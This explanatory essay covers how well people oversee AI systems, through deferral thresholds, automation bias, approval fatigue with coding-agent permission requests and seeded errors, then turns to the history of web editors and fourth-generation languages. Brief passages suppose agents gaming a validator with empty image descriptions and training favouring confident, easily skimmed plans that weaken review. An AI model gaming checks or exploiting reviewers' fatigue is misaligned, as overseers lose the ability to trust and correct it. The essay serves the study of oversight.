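In September 2026, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried this on hospital records, running 16 systems on 750 clinical audits in *READY or Not*. In one audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan, compare blood tests from before and after, check that the patient was not already on dialysis, and apply the medical definition. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. "Indeterminate" was the right answer for a fifth of the cases.

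The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. For each system, they used the first half to choose the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while reaching a target reliability plus a safety margin of five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half reached the target. The table shows six of the systems at a target of 76%. Discrimination, as in the Princeton tests, measures how well a system's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

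| System | Accuracy alone | Discrimination | Share sent to people | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
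| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differ in accuracy by one case out of 375. But people have to review 392 of every 1,000 audits with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicates which of its answers are wrong.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). But with so few systems, and accuracies all between 66% and 76%, a moderate correlation in either direction would also fit the data. The result does show that a buyer can't infer one from the other.

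The share of cases sent to people at a single target is also a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 are equally accurate and Qwen ranks its answers better, yet it sent almost twice as many cases to people. This is because the systems tend to output round confidence values, and a threshold can only fall between two values that a system uses. The closest threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro output only five different confidence values across all its cases, and it could meet the requirement only by sending every case to people.

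The systems' stated confidence also varied too little between kinds of answer. Their "yes" answers were right 86% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 89%. Their "medically ambiguous" answers were right only 34% of the time, but their average stated confidence was still 80%.

### Why GLM-5.2 failed, and why thresholds need fresh cases

GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy and sent the fewest cases to review, but it was the only one of the 16 models that failed to qualify. Its threshold had reached at least 81% on the first half of the cases, as the margin required, but only 76.2% on the second half. That was just above the target, but the lower bound, 72.5%, was below it. Better reviewers could not have made GLM-5.2 qualify, because it answered 89% of cases itself. Even perfect reviewers would have added only about one percentage point (a tenth of the 10.9% of cases sent to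 review).

The drop between the two halves is to be expected, because people try many thresholds and keep the one that does best on the cases at hand. Some thresholds do well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases. Chatrath and colleagues tested 31 targets for each system, or 496 combinations. With the five-point margin, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified on the second half, compared with 46% without it. If the shop tunes its threshold on last month's refunds, it should test the threshold on this month's before relying on it. If the test fails, it needs another batch of new refunds for the next attempt.

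### The assumed reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right; no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. Overall reliability is a weighted average of the system's accuracy on the cases it accepts and the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. No system reached 90% accuracy on its accepted cases at any threshold, so overall reliability could not exceed 90%. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% already required 90% reliability, and every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people.

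The comparison between systems depends on the assumption as well. Here are the shares sent to people at the 76% target if reviewers are worse or better than assumed:

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average over all systems and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 becomes very large with weaker reviewers and nearly disappears with perfect ones. It also narrows, to 41.6% against 46.9%, if a correct verdict counts only when the agent reached it without a serious procedural mistake.

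Buyers may find it more useful to know the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement still qualifies. At its chosen threshold, Sonnet 5 qualifies if reviewers get 68% of their cases right. GPT-5.4 needs 81%, and GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89%.

Assuming 90% accuracy for reviewers is probably generous, because they don't get a random sample. In the shop's example, the assistant gets 725 requests right overall, including 588 of those it accepts, so it is right on only 137 of the 300 it passes on, or 46%. Those 300 requests are likely to be hard for the clerk too. The clerk also sees the assistant's answer before deciding, and more than half of those answers are wrong.

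### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers faced the problem of using people as backups long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer did the routine work and an operator took over when something went wrong. She observed that designers who try to remove operators because they think them unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

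Operators in this position lose the skills they need, because physical skill fades without practice and unused knowledge becomes slow to recall. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. The people who first supervised automated plants had usually run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have that experience.

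She also thought that no one could watch effectively for rare faults. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge those decisions is an "impossible task".

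Selective automation avoids part of this. More than half of the proposals that reach the shop's clerk are wrong, so the clerk is not watching for rare errors. But the clerk still loses skill, because someone who no longer handles ordinary refunds has less and less sense of what one looks like. Nobody checks the 700 requests the assistant accepts, of which 112 are wrong.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

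Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

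Suppose the shop's clerk behaves like the very experienced radiologists. The assistant is right on 46% of the requests it passes on, so the clerk would get about 62% of them right, and overall reliability would fall from 86% to about 77%. The radiologists' figures come from a different job, so this is only an illustration, but 62% is well below the assumed 90%, and below even the 68% that Sonnet 5 needs.

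Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. One group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.

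The work needed to correct an error also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested greenhouse-gas figures against tables in company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong suggestions as a result. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic.

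However, some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own work. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were experts at familiar tasks, but no patient depended on their answers, and three wrong cases in six is a far higher error rate than most products would have. A clerk who has to answer for every bad refund may well do better than they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that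 the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

### Approving everything

By default, many coding agents ask permission before running a command, so a developer may get dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

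Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. An automated check that uses a classifier to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early.

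The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Having a person review the commands that passed the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people who could lose their own files might read requests more carefully. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people chose which mode to use and a model graded the harm. But real users don't seem especially cautious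 either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts. For example, developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is right because it passes the tests. Over time they do less of the underlying work and understand less of it, which makes them less able to spot problems.

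The paper adds a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Such plans make the next reviewer's job harder.

It is a position paper with no new experiments. Some of its evidence is developers' accounts of their own boredom, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence for short-term approval fatigue is stronger than the evidence that agents do lasting damage to people's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are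 changing too fast for people to get used to them. The first point is convincing, but rapid change could also help, since builders can make newer agents easier to supervise.

### Designing the review

The most consistent advice is to make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely on a model too much, but help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to a model as its output gets harder to verify. The shop therefore has reason to keep the redesign in which the clerk compares the order, the policy line and the proposed amount. A paragraph from the model arguing for the refund would mostly give the clerk more to check. Given what Beck and colleagues found, correcting the amount should take no more clicks than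 accepting it.

Showing people exactly what would change helps for the same reason. If the assistant wants to change a customer's record, the clerk should see the old and new values side by side, as programmers do when they review code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together, instead of asking about each step. Anthropic's data give this some indirect support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People do seem to read the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they catch more errors.

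Grouping comparable cases should also help. A clerk who sees twenty refunds for the same $60 headphones will notice the one for $600, but might miss it between refunds for a kettle and a coat. This claim is based mostly on reasoning. One weakness of batches is that the clerk can approve all twenty refunds with one click.

Reviewers can also be asked to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This is a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing, and it reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It normally defeats the purpose of automation, because the person does the whole job, but it makes more sense for cases the system has already marked as doubtful. If the assistant is wrong on more than half of these, the clerk loses little by not seeing its answer first.

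A warning attached to the individual case may work too. In the follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. They saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

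### Planting errors to test reviewers

Seeded errors are known mistakes that a company puts in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch them. They would let the shop measure the reviewer accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues had to assume. If the shop plants 100 wrong refunds over a few months and the clerk catches 90, it can be 95% confident that the catch rate for errors like these is at least about 84%. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high. The software also has to cancel any planted refunds that the clerk approves.

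Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought it would only make them distrust the system. Her objection matters less if the planted errors are few and are meant to measure attention. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planting errors, worry that records of who missed what are a form of workplace surveillance. They suggest using a miss as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers use the results to rank staff, clerks may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

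### Fewer requests for approval

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. The shop could let the assistant look up orders and draft replies freely, and require approval only for payments above its cap, irreversible changes, and messages that promise something outside the policy. Anthropic's automated check works roughly like this. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

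Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six, so asking less often isn't enough. The few requests that remain also need to look different from routine ones and state the consequence, such as "this deletes 1,200 customer records and there is no backup".

Reviewers also need practice at the work itself. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator, and noted that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise agents, along with breaks and task rotation. In the shop, the clerk could settle a few dozen ordinary refunds each week without the assistant. Comparing the clerk's decisions with the assistant's answers would also show how well the assistant handles requests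 that nobody else checks.

### A permanent part of the design, or a patch?

The formula gives a reason to treat human review as temporary. Passing a case on helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the system to get it right. In the shop's example, the clerk does much better than the system on doubtful requests, but that advantage shrinks as models improve, and Anthropic's classifier already does far better than its testers on permission requests. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited by Chatrath and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If so, a company that keeps a person in the process out of habit may be paying for a step that makes its product less reliable.

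Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should have a lasting role. They don't expect agents to become infallible, partly because agents serve people whose wishes differ and sometimes conflict. They also point out that approvals are a poor guide for training if people haven't read what they approved, so better models depend on good oversight. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Bainbridge expected the public not to accept dangerous systems with no human component.

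Requiring a person to be present doesn't make that person effective, though. Chatrath and colleagues cite the argument that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking, and Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. When the purpose of human review is to catch mistakes, a company should measure it like any other check and drop it where a machine does better.

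But some cases are doubtful because nobody has decided what should happen. The shop's policy doesn't mention gifts, for example, so even a more accurate model couldn't determine whether a customer may return one. Someone at the shop has to decide, based on what the shop can afford and how it wants to treat its customers. They can then add the rule to the policy, and the assistant can handle the next gift return without them.

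## Visual web editors: what FrontPage and Dreamweaver promised and delivered

Reviewers can catch only the errors they can see. The shop's clerk sees the order, the policy line and the proposed refund side by side. In the 1990s, many people built websites with visual editors, also called WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") editors. The user arranged text and pictures on the screen, and the editor wrote the code. Users saw only the finished page, and many of its faults were in code they never looked at.

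That code is HTML, which marks what each part of a page is, such as a heading, a paragraph or a link. The reader's browser draws the page according to the width of the window, the available fonts and the reader's settings. An editor draws the page once, in its own window. Other browsers, screen readers (which read pages aloud to blind people) and the next person's editor then have to work from the code alone.

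### One box, from drag to breakage

Suppose the owner of the shop makes a returns page in Dreamweaver CS3, the 2007 version of the leading professional editor, and draws a box for the refund policy with the mouse. According to Adobe's *About AP elements in Dreamweaver, HTML code for AP Div elements*, the editor inserts a "div", a general-purpose container, and writes style code that fixes its position and exact size. For a box of 160 by 170 pixels, that code would look something like this:

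```
#apDiv1 { position: absolute; left: 60px; top: 40px;
          width: 160px; height: 170px; }
```

The owner types ten lines of text, each 17 pixels high, which fill the box exactly. The owner then draws a second box, ten pixels below the first, for the returns desk's telephone number. The page looks right in Dreamweaver and in the owner's browser.

Later the owner adds five lines to the policy. In Dreamweaver's editing view, the box stretches down to fit them. In a browser, it stretches only if the owner has set a property called Overflow to Visible, according to Adobe's *View or set properties for a single AP element*. If Overflow is set to Hidden, customers can't see the last five lines, while the owner still sees all fifteen in Dreamweaver.

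Setting it to Visible brings the text back but causes trouble for readers who enlarge the text. If a customer with poor eyesight makes it 50% larger, each line is 1.5 times as high, and there are about 1.5 times as many lines because fewer words fit across the box. Even the original ten lines then need about 380 pixels. The second box's position is also fixed, so the policy runs over the telephone number.

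The code can also put content in the wrong order. Suppose the owner draws two headings, "Full refund" and "Store credit", then a list of goods under each, and the code keeps that order. A screen reader will read both headings and then both lists, so the listener can't tell which goods qualify for a refund and which for store credit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, counts this as an accessibility failure in *Technique F1*.

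Anyone who later takes over the page may also have trouble with it. Dreamweaver had a command that turned drawn boxes into a table. O'Reilly's *The AP Elements Panel*, from a later manual, told readers not to use it because the bloated code broke when people edited the page.

### From Bravo to Dreamweaver

WYSIWYG editing began with printed documents. In 1974 Butler Lampson, Charles Simonyi and their colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote Bravo, a program that displayed text on the screen much as it would look on paper. Xerox could make the two match because it controlled both the screen and the printer, whereas the author of a web page has no control over the reader's equipment.

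FrontPage, from a small company called Vermeer Technologies, came out in November 1995. Microsoft bought Vermeer two months later and promised that people could build "high-quality Web sites without programming" (Microsoft, 1996). In April, when Microsoft announced the next version, Chris Peters, the vice president in charge of the product, said that web publishing was "not just for webmasters any more". The technology site CNET recommended that version in June, and a Microsoft press release quoted CNET's amazement that people could make such rich pages without touching HTML.

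Many professionals had rejected visual editors because the programs rewrote HTML that they had typed by hand, according to Macromedia (1997), which launched Dreamweaver that December to solve the problem. Macromedia promised that Dreamweaver would leave existing code alone and included a full text editor, in effect accepting that visual editing alone was not enough. The History of the Web traces the design to "19 Dreams", a document in which Kevin Lynch described what his research had found people wanted from a web editor. Route Fifty's review, *Dreamweaver brings ease to HTML coding* (1998), praised the program's two linked windows, one showing the page and the other the code, where a change in either appeared instantly in the other.

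Reviewers who looked at the output were less impressed than CNET. Jim Allan (2000), in *Frontpage 2000 Conformance review*, tested FrontPage for the Texas School for the Blind and Visually Impaired. FrontPage did not ask for a description when a user inserted an image, so a screen reader would have nothing to read out. When it converted a word-processor document, it turned the headings into ordinary text formatted to look like headings, which software could no longer recognise as headings.

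Some users knew about FrontPage's faults and kept using it. The owner of a site with more than 700 pages wrote Ex Astris Scientia's *The Frontpage 2000 Bug Collection*, but would not have wanted to lose the program's conveniences "even if the final result often looks different than Frontpage made me believe".

### What Opera found in 3.5 million pages

In January 2008 the browser company Opera ran about 3.5 million pages through the W3C's validator, which checks a page's code against the rules of its HTML version. Opera's *MAMA* reports that only 4.13% passed. Earlier surveys had found 0.71% in 2001 and 2.58% in 2006. Opera could compare editors because many leave their name in a hidden "generator" tag. Content management systems, which store a site's text separately and insert it into templates, often do the same.

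| Software named in the page | Pages | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple iWeb | 2,504 | 81.9% |
| Typo3 (content management) | 18,067 | 12.7% |
| WordPress (content management) | 16,594 | 9.0% |
| *All pages* | *3,509,180* | *4.1%* |
| Adobe Dreamweaver | 5,954 | 3.4% |
| Adobe GoLive | 41,865 | 2.6% |
| Microsoft FrontPage | 347,095 | 0.6% |
| Blogger (content management) | 9,907 | 0.3% |

Two omissions probably explain much of FrontPage's score. Allan had noticed that it left out the DOCTYPE, a line at the top of a page stating which version of HTML it uses, unless the user added one to the template. He still credited FrontPage with producing valid code, but the W3C's validator counts a missing DOCTYPE as an error. Wilson's *MAMA*, the full version of Opera's study, found this error on 39% of all pages. HTML 4 also requires every image to have alternative text, even if the text is empty, so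 a page would also fail if the user inserted a picture without typing a description.

FrontPage lowered the average only slightly. Without its pages, the pass rate would have been 4.5%, so pages made with other tools or written by hand also nearly always failed. Passing is hard partly because a single mistake anywhere fails the page, just as one wrong step can spoil an agent's long task.

The Dreamweaver figure is much less reliable than FrontPage's. *WaSP Expanding Scope of Its Collaboration with Adobe to Advance Web Standards* (Sullivan, 2008) described Dreamweaver as the most widely installed WYSIWYG tool, yet Opera found 58 times as many FrontPage pages as Dreamweaver pages. Most Dreamweaver pages evidently carried no tag, and the few that did may be unusual.

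The tag also doesn't show whether the software or a person caused an error. Someone could make a page in FrontPage, edit it by hand for years and leave the tag in place. Valid pages often become invalid as people change them. Of 50 W3C member companies whose home pages passed validation in 2006 and which were still members in 2008, half no longer passed. Opera drew its sample from a web directory. Wilson estimates that up to 80% of the directory's entries were home pages, which may differ from pages deeper in a site.

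Above all, validity is a weak measure of quality. Opera compares the validator to a spell-checker and notes that a valid page can look terrible, while a page with hundreds of errors can work reasonably well. Browsers had been adapted to handle such pages. Opera found that about 85% of the pages would trigger "quirks" modes, in which browsers imitate older browsers.

### Why iWeb did so well

Apple released iWeb, a program for home users, in 2006. Wilson calls its pass rate "freakishly high" but gives no reason for it. *Apple's iWeb* (2006) quotes the likeliest explanation available, from a message sent to a W3C mailing list that September. According to the message, iWeb ensured that the code was properly formed and put an empty description on every foreground image.

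An empty image description passes the validator, but it also marks the image as decoration for screen readers to skip, even when the page is about that photograph. The software follows the formal rule while defeating its purpose, much as constrained decoding can guarantee that a model's reply is valid JSON but not that it is true.

Restricted templates may also be part of the explanation, but they can't account for the result alone. Apple supplied designs with the layout and formatting already set and told users they needed no HTML, but it also let them customise the designs. FrontPage and Blogger had templates too, and Blogger had the lowest pass rate in the table.

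A more important restriction was probably that users could not edit HTML in iWeb. They worked on a design, and iWeb rewrote all the code each time they published it, so Apple had to get the code right only once. One page in the mailing-list thread, given as an example of iWeb code that was not even well-formed, had scripts added by its author. This is consistent with errors coming from users' own additions, but a single page is weak evidence. iWeb also had the advantage of being new. Its pages were at most two years old, while FrontPage's could date from the 1990s.

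iWeb's pages were often poor. People on the mailing list complained that it positioned everything by the pixel, as in the refund-policy example, and a follow-up message objected that it marked up paragraphs with general-purpose containers. *Apple iWeb*, a furious blog post by a developer, describes an iWeb site that showed no content or navigation when scripts were switched off in the browser. iWeb's 82% pass rate shows that Apple took care over the validator's rules, but not that its pages were better for readers than the 18% of GoLive or WordPress pages that a person might have liked best.

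### Better defaults, separate templates and better browsers

Dreamweaver improved because outsiders pushed for specific changes. In 2001 the Web Standards Project, a campaign group of web professionals, set up a task force to work with Macromedia's engineers. Its goals, listed in *Dreamweaver Task Force*, included getting the program to produce valid code by default and stop damaging layouts made elsewhere. The next version, Dreamweaver MX, met most of these goals in May 2002, according to the group's *MX Assessed*. Dreamweaver 4 had inserted its own styling into valid layouts, despite the 1997 promise, and MX stopped doing so. Macromedia also moved the tool for drawing fixed boxes off the main toolbar. An outdated way of formatting text remained the default because the replacement came too late in development.

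In a content management system, by contrast, a developer writes the template once and everyone else types into it. Most of the popular systems did better than average in Opera's survey, but a bad template spreads its errors to every page, as Blogger's did.

Website builders such as Wix and Squarespace later brought back visual editing for people who don't write code, and low-code platforms extended it to whole applications. Templates and content management systems, which take most decisions about code away from the user, support the common view that visual tools succeeded once their makers attempted less. Dreamweaver is an exception, because professionals adopted it for the greater access it gave them to the code.

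Browsers changed as well. Paz, in *The Renaissance Of No-Code For Web Designers* (2020), blames the weakness of the 1990s tools on the web itself. Browsers displayed pages inconsistently, and CSS, the web's styling language, could describe single objects but not how they should fit together. Editors had to calculate positions themselves, which led to bulky, inaccessible code. Newer layout features let a tool state that one box sits below another, and the browser calculates the positions. On the shop's page, the telephone number would then move down when the policy got longer. Paz works for Wix and has a reason to say the problem is solved, but the technical point is sound.

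*It wasn't the idea that failed* (2025) points out that game developers largely adopted visual tools while most web developers kept using text editors. A game usually ships with the engine its designers used, so players see roughly what the designers saw, which makes games more like Bravo and its printer than like the web.

According to the same article, written by an employee of a company selling a rival visual tool, accessibility specialists repeated the old complaint in May 2025, when the design company Figma launched a product that publishes designs directly as websites. Better browsers had made good output possible, but a vendor's tool still had to produce it.

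### How far the comparison with generative models holds

The closest similarity is that output can look right to the person who asked for it and still be faulty. One of the iWeb critics wrote that "the average author will not understand that they are doing anything wrong". The same is true of someone who asks a coding agent for a web page and judges it by opening it. In both cases the faults often cause problems for somebody else, such as a blind customer or the next developer.

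However, browsers hid many of the editors' mistakes, which made the editors more useful than one would expect from their pass rates. When a tag is missing, a browser fills in the likely structure and still displays the page. A generative model writing a simple web page benefits from this just as FrontPage did, but nothing similar corrects a refund assistant that invents a thirty-day limit.

Both kinds of tool also let more people do skilled work. About one page in ten in Opera's survey named FrontPage. Many of those sites might otherwise not have existed, and for a small club or shop an invalid page was probably better than none. *Lost Tools of the Web*, a 2025 blog post, treats tools based on language models as successors to FrontPage and argues that each wave of such tools starts out clumsy and ridiculed, then matures. That argument is based on the tools that matured, and as with Gartner's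 curve, the ones that disappeared are easy to forget.

The most important difference from a generative model is that an editor is deterministic, so its users could learn its faults, write them down and work around them. Someone who knew that FrontPage omitted the DOCTYPE could add it to the template once. A List Apart's *Modifying Dreamweaver to Produce Valid XHTML* showed readers how to edit one of the program's menu files so that its Bold command wrote a more meaningful tag from then on. Prompting a model for the same thing only makes the better tag more likely. People could even learn HTML from the linked windows, by making a change and seeing exactly what it did to the code.

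A bug list for a model goes out of date, whereas one for FrontPage 2000 did not, because that program wrote the same code in 2008 as on the day it came out. Dreamweaver took more than four years, from December 1997 to May 2002, to produce valid code by default, as engineers rewrote particular behaviours one by one. Models have improved faster, as the accuracy scores in the Princeton tests show, and on many tasks at once, but an upgrade can also break something that worked.

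Web pages were far easier to check than most model output is. The validator was free, gave an exact answer and listed each error, and by February 2008 people were submitting 700,000 to 800,000 pages a day to it, up from about 80,000 in 2001. Yet nearly 96% of the pages in Opera's survey failed, including slightly more than half of those that displayed a W3C badge for valid HTML. A team that gives users a way to check a model's work should expect many of them not to use it. Running the check automatically avoids that problem, and coding agents can already run a validator and fix the errors it reports. But an agent could also learn to satisfy the validator by putting an empty description on every picture, as iWeb did.

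## Programming without programmers: fourth-generation languages and low-code platforms

FrontPage wrote HTML for people who didn't know it. Since the early 1980s, makers of business software have made the larger promise that people who can't program can build whole applications. Many of the early products were fourth-generation languages (4GLs), in which users state the result they want and the system works out the procedure.

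Suppose the shop's manager wants a list of refunds over $100, largest first. In COBOL, the usual business language of the time, a programmer would write instructions to open the refunds file, read each record, compare its amount with 100, keep the matches, sort them and print them. In SQL, a database language that people often class as a 4GL, the whole request takes two lines:

```
SELECT customer, amount FROM refunds
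WHERE amount > 100 ORDER BY amount DESC
```

The consultant James Martin made the case for such tools in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982). He argued that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that users would have to build many applications themselves. In 1985 he proposed that a language should count as a fourth-generation language only if people got results with it in a tenth of the time they needed with COBOL.

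### Why faster coding saves less than it seems to

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known reason for doubt in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He argued that a better language removes only accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools. An example is the labour of expressing a design in a clumsy language. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself, because someone must still decide exactly what the software should do and make its parts agree with one another and with the outside world.

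If accidental difficulty takes up a share $a$ of the work, even a perfect tool can speed up the whole by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A tenfold gain is therefore possible only if more than nine-tenths of the work is accidental, and Brooks thought earlier advances had already removed too much of the accidental work for that to be true. A 4GL would make it easier for the shop to program a rule about returning gifts, but somebody would still have to decide what the rule is.

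The market research firm INPUT made a similar argument in *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), which estimated that programming and testing made up about 15% of a system's lifetime cost. A 4GL that made both five times faster would save four-fifths of that, or 12% of the total, and one that eliminated the work entirely would save only 15%. Maintenance took about 60%, and INPUT thought that 4GLs did little to reduce it.

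By the same formula, 4GLs are better suited to small jobs. If a manager wants a report once, most of the work may be coding. If coding is 80% of the work, a language that makes it five times faster saves 64% of the effort, and nobody has to maintain the result.

The argument is also not quite right to assume that tools have no effect on the essential part. A team with a 4GL could show users a working draft early and find out what it had misunderstood. Brooks himself recommended this kind of prototyping. INPUT accepted the point but thought it equally likely that teams in a hurry to get something running would skimp on analysis.

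### New Jersey's motor-vehicle system

In 1983 New Jersey hired the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse, without competitive bidding, to build a system for driving licences, vehicle registrations, traffic violations and fees for at most $6.5 million. Price Waterhouse chose to write it in Ideal, a 4GL from Applied Data Research that had more than 600 customers. INPUT reports that the firm justified the choice by the time it expected to save on coding and testing. Price Waterhouse installed the system in ten stages between 4 January and 24 June 1985.

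The system was supposed to support 1,000 terminals but failed at 200, according to INPUT, which relied on press reports. Responses that should have taken three to five seconds took more than five minutes. Renewal notices went to the wrong drivers, and many police cars were registered to the wrong town. Because the records were unreliable, the state police stopped citing drivers for not registering their vehicles.

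By October the state had a backlog of 1.4 million transactions to enter into the system, according to the Asbury Park Press article *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985). The newspaper reported that overtime was costing $160,000 a month and that the state was withholding $1.4 million from Price Waterhouse. The state's First Assistant Attorney General called Ideal "grossly inadequate" for the job.

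### What people knew before the launch

The New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) contains testimony from the main parties. John Singel, the project's technical adviser at Price Waterhouse, said that the first warning came in late October or early November 1984, when about half the programs were finished. Someone from ADR said in a meeting that the system might respond slowly with a lot of terminals. When asked how many, the person mentioned trouble at about 80 on another job, which ran on a much smaller computer.

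In response to the remark, Price Waterhouse brought its stress tests forward. Each test took about two weeks to prepare. Staff at the motor-vehicle division shut down their workstations at 3 p.m. and worked overtime until 8 p.m., entering transactions as fast as they could. The first results were only fair, but the engineers fixed faults in the test set-up and then got good results. They then raised the number of terminals in steps from 40 to about 150, the most they could find operators for.

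In at least one test, the system handled nearly as many transactions as the state expected in daily use. Singel said this had fooled the team, because Ideal was far more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions. The largest test used only 15% of the terminals the system was supposed to support. The engineers also noticed that signing on was slow, but gave the problem a low priority because each operator would sign on only once a day.

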